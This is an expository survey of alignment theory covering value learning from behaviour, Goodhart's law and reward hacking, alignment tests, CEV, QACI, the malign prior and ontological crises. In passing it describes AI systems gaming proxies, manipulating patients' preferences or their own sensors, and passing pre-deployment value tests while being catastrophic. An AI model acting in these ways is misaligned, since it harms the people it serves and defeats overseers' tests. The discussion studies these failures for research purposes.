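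People infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reconcile this with the theorem by arguing that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, such as that nobody is reliably wrong about everything. They call these normative assumptions, and want researchers to find a small set of them that would allow a machine to learn the rest. The theorem also covers only inference from behaviour. Knowledge of how Ana's brain works might rule out the explanation that she acts by reflex, but someone would still have to judge which brain activity counts as valuing something.

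### What happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong

A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(β*Q*). Here *Q* is the expected reward from taking the action and then acting optimally, and β measures how reliably they choose well. Suppose Ana gives drug A in 88% of cases and drug B in 12%. With β = 1, *Q* is higher for drug A by ln(88/12), or about 2.

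If this assumption is exactly right, it can be proved that any reward function that fits a person's behaviour ranks all policies in the same order as her true reward function, as Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. This holds even if the assumed value of β is wrong. If Ana's β is really 2, the true difference between the drugs is 1, but all the other differences shrink by the same factor, so the ranking is unchanged.

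It is much more serious for the learner to be wrong about the discount factor or the probabilities of an action's results. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when their rankings are exactly opposite. They prove that if the learner is even slightly wrong about either one, the reward function it infers can be about 0.5 away from the true one, which is a very large error.

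The linen cupboard shows how this can happen. Suppose the robot assumes Ana's discount factor is 0.99 when it is 0.98. With a factor of 0.99, the three cupboard rewards cancel out, so a reward function that includes them fits Ana's behaviour as well as one that doesn't. But with her real factor they don't cancel, and entering the cupboard and staying there forever is worth 500. If we multiply the three rewards by a hundred, they still cancel at 0.99, but at 0.98 the cupboard is worth 50,000 and may outweigh everything Ana cares about.

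Small errors in observing behaviour can also change which preferences are inferred. A nurse who chooses drug A 50.1% of the time and one who chooses it 49.9% of the time have opposite preferences, but it would take a huge number of observations to tell them apart. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for a wide class of assumptions about behaviour. The result is less worrying than it sounds, because their measure of the distance between preferences ignores how strong the preferences are, and neither nurse would lose much if the robot confused them.

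These worst-case results show that a badly wrong reward function can fit the data, but a learner might never choose it. For example, a method that favoured small rewards would leave out the ones for the cupboard. Skalse and Abate suggest limiting the set of reward functions that the learner considers, but the true one then has to be in the set. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions that researchers can also improve the assumptions themselves, either by adding known human biases to the model by hand or by trying to learn the model from data. Learning the model must also deal with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that researchers can't separate a person's biases from her values using behaviour alone.

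### Goodhart's law

If we can't recover human values exactly, we could give an AI system an approximation. The main difficulty is that a proxy tends to stop tracking what we care about once someone optimizes it, which is known as Goodhart's law. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gives the example of universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look more selective.

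In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot that gradually changes the world to increase a proxy for what people value. People care about several attributes of the world and prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The proxy includes only some of these attributes.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true utility is the sum of the four. The resource limit is that the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Here is one way this could go, with numbers added and no attribute allowed to fall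 below zero:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimizing the proxy also raises the true utility, which reaches its maximum of 20. After that, every gain in the proxy lowers the true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little and spend the resources on an attribute in the proxy.

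In the table, the loss is limited because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the true utility ends up as low as you like. This requires that, within the resource limit, gains in some attributes can't make up for unlimited losses in another. The condition fails if, for example, the system can always exchange one unit of well-being for one unit of revenue and people value the two equally, because the total then stays the same however far the exchange goes.

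In this model, the designers would have kept the gains if they had stopped the system midway and given it a new proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates to the proxy can benefit people, even under adversarial assumptions about the robot. The system must let people change its goal.

A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding something that people value only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small mistake of this sort can have severe effects. Suppose curing a patient is worth 1,000 but takes 100 steps, an average of 10 per step. If the proxy also gives 50, a twentieth of the reward for a cure, for every step a robot spends tending a well-stocked medicine cabinet, the robot gets the most reward by tending the cabinet forever. A system that learns from behaviour could easily make this mistake, because it will often observe nurses stocking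 the cabinet.

### When nobody can game a proxy

Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy is completely safe to optimize. Let *J*₁(π) be the expected true reward of a policy π and *J*₂(π) its expected proxy reward. They call the two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π increases the proxy reward and reduces the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, improving the proxy reward can never reduce the true reward.

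Suppose a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone higher than cleaning both other rooms, which the owner would like better. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen isn't hackable. It sometimes gives equal scores to options that the owner values differently, but it never scores the worse option higher.

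The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.5 is worth 0.5 by both measures. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.4 is worth 1.4 to the owner but 0.4 by the proxy, so the first option scores higher by the proxy even though it is worse for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, if we allow all random policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions assigns all policies the same value. We can represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. A reward function then assigns higher values to points further in some direction. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ, we can always find a small change in policy that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true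 reward.

The result is more hopeful if the robot has only a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of the theorem for this case. As long as the points for the policies on the list don't all lie on one line, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without valuing them all equally. But the theorem doesn't help find this proxy without already knowing the true reward. The paper also proves a similar impossibility result for agents that plan with an imperfect world model, but it gives no such guarantee for finite lists in that setting.

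Unhackability is a very strict requirement, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy fails if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, including a pair of terrible policies that no system would ever use. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore compares policies with a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy. If the base policy is the starting point of the recommendation example, stopping midway isn't hacking, but going to the end is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a repaired proxy is unhackable in this weaker sense.

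### How strict an alignment test must be

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether an AI system could pass a test of its values before deployment and still be disastrous. They model people's values as a function *f* on the possible states of the world, and the system's values as another function *g*. Passing the test guarantees that *g* is similar to *f* in some specified way.

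In this definition, an optimizer is anything that takes a value function *g*, an initial probability distribution over states and a level of power *k*, and returns a new distribution. With zero power, the distribution doesn't change. More power never lowers the expected value of *g*, and as *k* grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states where *g* is close to its maximum. One example multiplies the probability of each state *x* by e^(*kg*(*x*)) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

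Cross and colleagues call *g* η-catastrophic if every optimizer of *g*, from every initial distribution, eventually brings the expected value of *f* to η or below. If η is the lowest value *f* can take, they call *g* catastrophic.

In one of their examples, an AI system controls two railway switches. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two ways of diverting one train, and 0 to diverting both, which causes a crash. The system agrees about the first three states but gives the crash a value of 1. If all four states are equally likely at first, the optimizer just described has these effects:

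| Power *k* | Probability of a crash | Expected value to the system | Expected value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Suppose the test limits the share of states on which *f* and *g* disagree. If people give no state a perfect value of 1, a catastrophic system can pass whenever the test allows even one disagreement. The proof uses a *g* that equals *f* everywhere except at the worst state, where *g* is 1. With 20 switches there are over a million states, so the test would have to rule out disagreement on even one state in a million.

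The requirement is weaker if people consider some states perfect. A catastrophic *g* must then disagree with *f* about every perfect state and at least one other state. If it agreed about a perfect state, an optimizer might end up there. If 99 out of 1,000 states are perfect, a test that keeps disagreement below 10% excludes every catastrophic system, provided that *f* takes at least three different values. But a system that passes could give both a perfect state and a crash a value of 1. Some optimizers would then choose the perfect state, so the system wouldn't count as catastrophic, even though others would choose the crash.

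Cross and colleagues also consider a world that can vary continuously, where the test allows small differences everywhere and large differences only with some low probability. However low that probability, a catastrophic system can pass the test, because its value function can have a very narrow spike at the worst state, which random sampling will almost certainly miss. A powerful optimizer searches for the highest point, so it will find the spike.

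In a third version, the test ensures that the system's proxy includes every attribute that people care about. This rules out the omissions that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied, but the weights can still be wrong. In the recommendation example, suppose the proxy includes all four attributes but weights revenue ten times as heavily as each of the others. The system ends up with about 9.9 for revenue and 1.0 for each other attribute. The true utility is 12.8, which is lower than in the first example, where the proxy omitted two attributes. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the attributes can take only a limited range of values, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when people give a value of η or less to some efficient state, meaning a state where no attribute can be increased without reducing another.

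These theorems show that catastrophic systems can pass the tests, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues admit that their spike isn't very natural. To estimate the risk, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each value function, and they point out that a general preference for simplicity isn't enough to determine this. The definition also concerns what happens as power grows without limit. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the better actions.

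A stricter test would give a real guarantee. Suppose *f* and *g* never differ by more than δ in any state. Let *x* be the state that the system considers best and *y* the state that people consider best. Then

*f*(*x*) ≥ *g*(*x*) − δ ≥ *g*(*y*) − δ ≥ *f*(*y*) − 2δ.

If δ is 0.05, people lose at most 0.1 compared with the best possible outcome, however powerful the system is. So the approximation can be imperfect, but it must be close in every state the optimizer could reach. Nobody can establish this by testing random states, and the best states according to *g* may be unlike anything people have evaluated.

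### Do values have a fixed formal description?

All these results assume that there is a true value function to learn or approximate. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) combines three problems to argue that no fixed formal object can represent human values well enough for robust alignment.

The first problem is David Hume's observation that facts alone don't imply anything about what ought to be the case. Someone may prefer one AI response to another because of a moral commitment, a whim, social pressure or a misunderstanding, and Spizzirri claims that more data about behaviour can't resolve which. But whether Ana acted on a whim is a fact about Ana, although we may need assumptions about her psychology to discover it, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. Needing those assumptions is a different problem from Hume's, which arises when we ask whether the robot ought to do what Ana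 values. We can include the answer as an assumption in a theorem, as we do with other claims that we can't prove.

Spizzirri then appeals to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure. If so, no utility function can represent them, because a utility function ranks every pair of outcomes. A system could keep several separate objectives and avoid any option that is worse on all of them. But it must still choose one of the remaining options, and Spizzirri objects that this requires hidden weights, an arbitrary choice or a human decision every time. A defender could reply that if neither of two options is better, an arbitrary choice between them isn't a mistake. This reply works for close cases, but the remaining options can include very bad ones, such as giving everything to revenue and nothing to well-being, so the system needs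 at least rough limits on the weights.

Combining different people's values is a further difficulty. Arrow's theorem rules out any method of combining rankings that meets three modest conditions, just as other theorems rule out meeting several fairness conditions at once. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports that Peter Eckersley used such impossibility results in 2018 to argue that no single objective can meet every reasonable requirement. Eckersley concluded that AI systems should always keep some uncertainty about their objectives. If we know how strongly people feel, we can get around Arrow's theorem by adding up their utilities. But we would have to decide how Ana's strong dislike of nausea compares with Carla's strong dislike of a rash, and we can't determine that from their rankings. Großmann also cites a 2024 result that standard methods for turning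 many people's preferences into a reward function can violate basic consistency axioms.

Spizzirri's third problem is that AI systems change the world that people wrote the specification for. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. It then becomes able to give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. "Transparent" could now mean either clear or faithful, and nobody had to choose between these when they wrote the specification. This is a good example of open texture. The problem is a strong argument against relying on one definition forever, but it matters much less for a robot that does a fixed job on one ward and has its specification reviewed every month.

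Spizzirri thinks the usual solutions undermine each other. Collecting more data about behaviour also produces more evidence of conflicting values, and keeping several objectives doesn't help if their meanings change. He accepts that this doesn't prove that every fixed specification must fail, and that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools. For more autonomous systems, he wants values that keep developing through contact with people. In his view, regular retraining isn't enough, because it only replaces one fixed target with another. He leaves open whether anyone can build such a system. It would be hard to prove anything about one, because the specification in a proof has to stay the same for as long as the guarantee lasts.

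### Is alignment solvable?

Großmann claims that alignment isn't well defined, that we couldn't guarantee it even if it were, and that it wouldn't be enough to make society safe.

In support of the first claim, he warns against calling a system misaligned just because something bad happened. People can describe almost any bad result afterwards as unintended, so they should state the target in advance, which formal specifications at least force them to do. But AI systems may change the values by which people judge them. For example, a robot that persuades its patients that heavy sedation is pleasant will satisfy their preferences by sedating them. A specification would have to state whether the patients' earlier or later preferences count.

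The claim that alignment isn't solvable rests partly on results about computation. Großmann cites a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every system of a sufficiently general kind, whether it has a given non-trivial alignment property. For simpler neural networks the problem is decidable but NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. As with the similar result about corrigibility, engineers could still design a particular system they know how to check. Großmann accepts that guarantees may be possible in restricted settings, so his conclusion is weaker than his title suggests.

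He also argues that very low failure rates may not be low enough. If robots make one serious mistake in every million doses and give ten million doses a day, they will make ten serious mistakes a day. This is a fair objection to treating a small probability as zero, but a guarantee that states the probability lets a hospital calculate the expected number of mistakes in advance.

The third claim is that systems may be safe separately but not together. Suppose two robots each use the controller that never gives a patient more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day. If they serve the same ward and keep separate logs, a patient could receive 8 grams. The theorem about each robot assumed that patients get paracetamol from nowhere else, and the second robot makes this false. Großmann cites a study in which groups of AI agents pursued business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on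 ethical criteria. He notes that none of the studies he cites shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. We could write a specification for the whole ward instead, but the world model would then have to include every robot and the people who respond to them.

Großmann considers the proposal that AI systems should follow principles from a fair process instead of a fixed set of values. He finds this more plausible than assuming that one set of values is correct, but objects that someone must then define a fair process. That might be easier than choosing the correct values, since two nurses who disagree about morphine may still agree on how the hospital should decide.

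## Defining human values indirectly

We can define something exactly without being able to list or calculate it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) gives the example of the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is a particular number even though no computer could ever count that far. Some alignment researchers want to define human values in a similar way, as whatever a specified process would conclude. The process might be a certain person reflecting for centuries under good conditions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this approach indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* contrasts it with specifying an AI's values directly.

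The AI system would act on its best estimate of the conclusion. Suppose the ward robot estimates a 70% chance that the process would put a dying patient's comfort above an extra day of life. If the process would, giving her morphine scores 0.8 and withholding it scores 0.4. If the process wouldn't, giving it scores 0.1 and withholding it scores 0.6. The expected score is 0.59 for giving the morphine and 0.46 for withholding it, so the robot gives it.

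The robot's estimate could be badly wrong, though. Mathematicians have a theorem that gives a very accurate estimate for primes, but none for what a person would conclude after centuries of reflection.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed an early version of the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided to take box A, but Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

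Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this to humanity. It is what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were better people by our own standards, and had developed further together. Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should act on these wishes only where they are predictable and agree with each other. The strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak and confused preference of 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. The AI should also need much more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. If people's extrapolated wishes are too chaotic, an early version of the system should suspend itself or call a programmer.

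CEV is not a formal definition, because Yudkowsky leaves the extrapolation as "something complicated". He points out that someone could call a program CEV even if it replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. Such a program could be exact and still be unrelated to what Fred wants.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, later proposed an exact version in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He wrote that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences, but he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes the proposal, we make a mathematical model of one person's brain and place it in a simulated environment, where it spends centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's utility function is whatever the modeled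 brain decides on.

### How QACI works

The question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) is a more detailed proposal from Tamsin Leake's research group, Orthogonal. It uses a record of a real conversation instead of a model of a brain. Suppose Ana is the user. Before the AI starts pursuing any goal, a program sends her a long file of random data, which is the question. She spends a day with it and sends back a file of her own, which is the answer. The AI's goal depends on what Ana would have answered if the question had been different, and hardly at all on her real answer.

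Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, turn this into mathematics, which we can summarize in six steps:

1. Consider every possible world that a computer program could generate, with more weight on simpler ones.
2. In each world, find the places where the question file could be stored.
3. Replace the question with a new one of the same length, such as a request for a good way to score actions.
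4. Run the altered world forward and look for Ana's answer.
5. Read the answer as a piece of mathematics that gives each of the AI's possible actions a score from 0 to 1.
6. Combine the scores from all the worlds and locations, with the appropriate weights.

The second step uses a pair of programs. The first, *f*, splits a complete state of the world into the question *b* and everything else, τ. The second, *g*, puts them back together. To ask Ana a different question *b*′, we compute *g*(*b*′, τ), a world with the new question in it. The pair is acceptable only if *f* can recover whatever question *g* puts in.

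The process can repeat, because Ana's answer can include instructions to ask her another question and use the result. An early answer might propose a rough list of considerations, and the next question might ask her to improve it. However, every question goes to Ana on the same morning, and she remembers nothing from the other rounds, so a thousand days of reflection would consist of a thousand separate days linked by notes.

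No computer could carry out these steps, because they involve the whole history of every possible world. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Leake replies that the AI only has to make good guesses about the result. We do something similar when we guess what a friend is thinking without simulating the universe up to this moment. In Leake's plan, the AI outputs a single action and stops. Leake expects this action to be building a better AI, so a bad first guess could be very harmful.

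Under this design, the AI can't improve its score by manipulating people, because the scores depend on what Ana would have written before the AI began to act.

### Finding Ana in a model of the world

A suitable program can find any question almost anywhere. Suppose the question is 0011 and part of a computer's memory contains 0110. A program that flips the second and fourth digits turns this into 0011, so it "finds" the question in memory that has nothing to do with Ana.

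QACI deals with this by giving less weight to longer programs. In the version Leake and Persson suggest, each extra bit divides a program's weight by 4, so a program that is 20 bits longer than another has about a trillionth of its weight. The question must be long and random so that only a long program can find it in unrelated memory. If it is millions of random bits long, such a program needs millions of bits just to list which digits to flip, while a program that reads Ana's hard disk can be much shorter.

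The question may also be stored in two places, on Ana's computer and in a backup. If we replace only the backup, Ana reads the file on her computer and answers the original question. Leake and Persson therefore require every answer to carry a signature, a long string of digits computed from the answer and the question Ana was supposed to receive. An answer to the original question would have the wrong signature.

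But they also rescale the results so that a location of the question doesn't lose weight when its answer is hard to find. This can undo some of the protection. Every program has at least a little weight, so a contrived one can still find a "signed answer" in the world where we changed only the backup. After rescaling, these spurious answers count as much as real answers would have.

Earlier attempts to locate a person by her behaviour ran into related problems. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) discusses the possibility that the shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour describes the whole universe rather than her in particular. Someone who controlled her surroundings could also control the behaviour we were trying to explain. QACI's model must include the whole universe, and QACI searches it for a file because a file is easier to specify exactly than a person.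 This relies on the unproved bridging assumption that the file leads to the right person in the right world.

### Can we trust the prior?

The weights on possible worlds form a prior, a probability distribution chosen before looking at any evidence. The best-known prior that gives more weight to shorter programs is the Solomonoff prior, a standard idealization of scientific reasoning. Christiano argued that it could be dangerous.

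Xu (2020) argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that some very short programs generate whole universes. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, for example, fit into a few lines but can produce very complicated patterns. Some of these universes probably contain intelligent agents with goals of their own. These agents could work out that someone in another universe was using the prior to make important decisions, and arrange for part of their own universe to reproduce everything that person had seen, followed by whatever would lead to the decisions the agents wanted. If describing their universe takes fewer bits than describing ours, their false predictions might get more weight than the true ones. For QACI, the agents would want to produce a copy of Ana's question together with an answer that suited them.

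*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior, so agents inside a program can't use it or simulate anyone who does, at least if we take "using the prior" literally. This objection is less reassuring for a real AI, which would have to use an approximation that agents elsewhere might also be able to compute.

Others have replied that if we really might be in a simulation run by such agents, a good prior should take this into account, so the prior isn't being attacked. Wyeth (2025) used to find this reply convincing but has partly changed his mind, as he explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*.

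Leake and Persson include some defences. They give less weight to programs that take a long time to run. When a program can find the question at several times in a world's history, they choose the time with the most weight, which is meant to favour Ana's original file over later copies. They also use two other large records, one made before the question and one after, to help identify the right world. These defences would make an attack harder, but Leake and Persson don't prove that they would prevent one.

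### Does the process output human values?

Suppose the mathematics does find Ana. Her answers might still not deserve to be called human values, or even her own values.

Defining a process exactly requires many choices that look technical but affect its conclusions. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of whether a simulated brain should feel hunger. Hunger makes people less generous and less able to think clearly, which is a reason to leave it out, but knowing what it is like to suffer may be part of what makes people care about others. Someone also has to decide how long the simulation should run. People have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years, but nobody has good intuitions about whether a simulated philosopher should stop after 200 years or 300.

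Christiano proposes letting the reflection run until it settles. If every reasonable version of the process reached the same conclusion, the technical choices wouldn't matter. This is similar to supervaluation, which accepts a claim only if it holds under every admissible definition. But reflection may reach different conclusions depending on where it starts. For example, a nurse who cares most about comfort and one who cares most about a longer life might each become more confident in her own priority over time.

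In QACI, the real question is random data, so if Ana opened the file and found a sensible question, she would know that she was in a hypothetical world. She might answer very carefully because so much depended on her answer, but she might also panic or use the opportunity to impose her own views on everyone else. Leake and her colleagues have suggested using longer intervals or several people, which could reduce the risk from one person having a bad day, though they would still have to choose the people.

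*extrapolating values without outsourcing* makes a different criticism of Christiano's proposal, that he formalized a way to hand the problem over to simulated people but not a way to extrapolate anyone's values. This seems accurate, so although we might be able to prove that an AI acts on Ana's eventual answer, the proof wouldn't show whether the answer was good.

Some philosophers doubt that people's preferences are the right target. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that some people are sociopaths or sadists. A defender of CEV could reply that cruel preferences might not survive better knowledge and reflection. This is a prediction about psychology, and nobody can run CEV to test it.

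### What if morality has no formula?

Readers of Leake's plan have objected to its reliance on mathematics. They say that people recognize right and wrong through learned patterns, as they recognize faces, and that nobody has a formula for deciding how to rescue someone from a burning house. If we can't write down our own morality as a formula we would be willing to obey blindly, they argue, we shouldn't expect an AI to become good by following one.

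A defender can accept almost all of this. The formula in QACI describes how to find Ana, who has the learned patterns, and how to ask her. It contains no moral rules. A photograph similarly lets us identify someone without a theory of faces. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, agrees that no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality well. He concludes that the best current plans combine corrigibility with indirect normativity.

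The objection still has some force, because people learn these patterns from ordinary life. Ana can recognize a patient in distress, but she has never had to score every action open to a very powerful AI. Reflection could take her far from the situations where her judgment is reliable. The ARC researcher finds a more modest version of indirect normativity most plausible. In this version, the AI would go by its user's current preferences to keep her safe and help her learn about the world, and would leave hard questions to her future self. The AI would then need to distinguish making the world better from making her think it was better, which he regards as an unsolved technical problem.

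### Diamonds and ontological crises

Indirect definitions avoid a problem that affects goals stated in terms of objects. Suppose we want an AI to make as much diamond as possible. "Diamond" isn't value-laden and is much less vague than "harm", so it seems easy to specify. We could ask the AI to maximize the number of carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. This works if the AI describes the world in terms of atoms and bonds. But a very capable AI may later describe the world in terms of quantum fields, or something that physicists haven't discovered. Its goal would then refer to things that don't appear in its model.

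de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties in which it describes the world. The agent has a utility function defined on the states of an old ontology, and it needs one for a new ontology that it now believes is more accurate.

One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc rejects this because we care about what happens in the world. An agent that wanted only certain inputs might manipulate its own sensors.

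He proposes a translation φ from the new states to the old ones. If *U* is the old utility function, the agent gives a new state *s* the utility *U*(φ(*s*)). To find φ, a program looks for a translation that lets each model imitate the other as closely as possible. We should be able to translate a new state into an old one, use the old model to predict the result of an action, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts.

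His example is an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers there are five positions. The second column below shows the best translation his program found in ten attempts, and the last column shows a different goal for comparison.

| New position | Old position | Utility if the goal is the right-hand end | Utility if the goal is the second position from the left |
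|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation handles the original goal very well, because both corridors have a right-hand end that the agent can see. With the other goal, it gives the new middle position a utility of 0.5. This value follows from the structure of the two models, but it doesn't show that whoever set the goal would be half satisfied. Similarly, a translation could give a drug that permanently changes what a patient wants half the disutility of a harm, although nobody had decided how to classify such a drug.

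De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it would take far too much computation for large models. More recently, Stuart Armstrong has studied how to extend a concept sensibly to new situations, such as extending mass from classical mechanics to special relativity. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) covers when this is possible and whether there is only one way to do it.

### Natural latents

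Another approach is to look for concepts that are guaranteed to have a counterpart in any good model of the world. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when this happens for latent variables, which a model uses to explain observations but which nobody observes directly.

Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of the world that we can observe. A variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

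- Mediation: once we know Λ, learning *X*₁ tells us nothing more about *X*₂.
- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

Suppose two laboratories each send a report on the same patient. Each report contains her blood group and its own random serial number. Her blood group is a natural latent because we can learn it from either report, and once we know it, reading one report doesn't help us predict the rest of the other.

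Now suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the reports, but Bob has never heard of blood groups and thinks in terms of genes. Alice's concept is still a function of Bob's, since a patient's genes determine her blood group. The reverse isn't true, because people with different genes can both be in group A. Bob's concept explains why the reports agree, but neither report reveals it completely, so it isn't a natural latent.

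Wentworth and Lorell prove in general that if one variable Λ satisfies mediation and another variable Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′. Suppose we know Λ but Λ′ could still have two different values. We could learn the correct value from *X*₁, which would give us information about *X*₂, because *X*₂ also determines Λ′. But mediation means that once we know Λ, we can't learn anything about *X*₂ from *X*₁. So Λ′ can have only one value given Λ.

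The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree in their predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, and that each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Alice can then be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "only if" part holds because Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his variable, since both trivially satisfy mediation. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of each, which means it satisfies redundancy.

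### Repeated flips of a biased coin

Real concepts rarely meet these conditions exactly, so it matters that the theorem tolerates errors. If mediation has an error of ε₁ bits and redundancy an error of ε₂ bits, then knowing Λ leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λ′.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias, meaning its probability of heads, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips the coin in two batches of 1,000. Let Λ be the coin's bias and Λ′ the side that came up more often in the first batch.

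The bias satisfies mediation exactly. If we know that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the first batch gives no further information about the second. The more frequent side nearly satisfies redundancy. The first batch determines it completely, and the second batch almost always has the same majority, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the more frequent side to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. A more careful calculation reduces this bound to 0.058 bits.

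Nearly all this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. With 1,000 flips, we can estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is uncertain mainly when the bias is between 0.47 and 0.53. About 6% of coins are in this range, and each contributes up to 1 bit.

The majority isn't a natural latent, because it fails mediation. If we know only that heads came up more often, we can still predict the second batch much better after learning that the first had 900 heads. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias to be an approximate natural latent, since both batches give nearly the same estimate of it. Including more decimal places makes the bias harder to recover from one batch, but including fewer means it explains less of the connection between the batches.

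### Could human values be a natural latent?

If human values were a natural latent, an AI with a very different ontology would still have a concept from which we could recover them. To apply the theorem to Ana, we could take *X*₁ to be her decisions this year and *X*₂ to be her decisions next year. The AI's model and ours would have to make the same predictions about both. Her decisions from either year alone would have to reveal her values, and once we knew her values, this year's decisions shouldn't help us predict next year's.

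This last condition is unlikely to hold, because Ana's habits, skills and biases also carry over from one year to the next. A variable that explained the whole connection would have to include them, and would then describe her whole character. We would still have to separate her values from the rest, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed we can't do from behaviour alone. Any variable we can recover from Ana's decisions is the same under their two opposite explanations of her, so a robot can't use it to work out which one is right.

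We could instead let *X*₁ be Ana's decisions and *X*₂ be Ben's. Redundancy then limits the natural latent to what we can learn from either nurse alone, which excludes anything they differ on. If they disagree about morphine, the latent won't contain an answer. This might suit someone who wanted an AI to act only on shared values, as Yudkowsky did, but it could leave out most of what matters in hard cases.

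The theorem allows for some error, which looks promising for vague concepts. If two sources agree about nearly all harms but differ about an hour of mild nausea, the concept could still translate with a small error. However, this error is an average over the situations to which the model assigns high probability, so it can be small even if the concept translates badly in rare cases. In the coin example, the concept translates almost perfectly for most coins and very badly for a few. A strong optimizer may select the rare situations where the concept is wrong, as with the random tests that Cross and colleagues studied.

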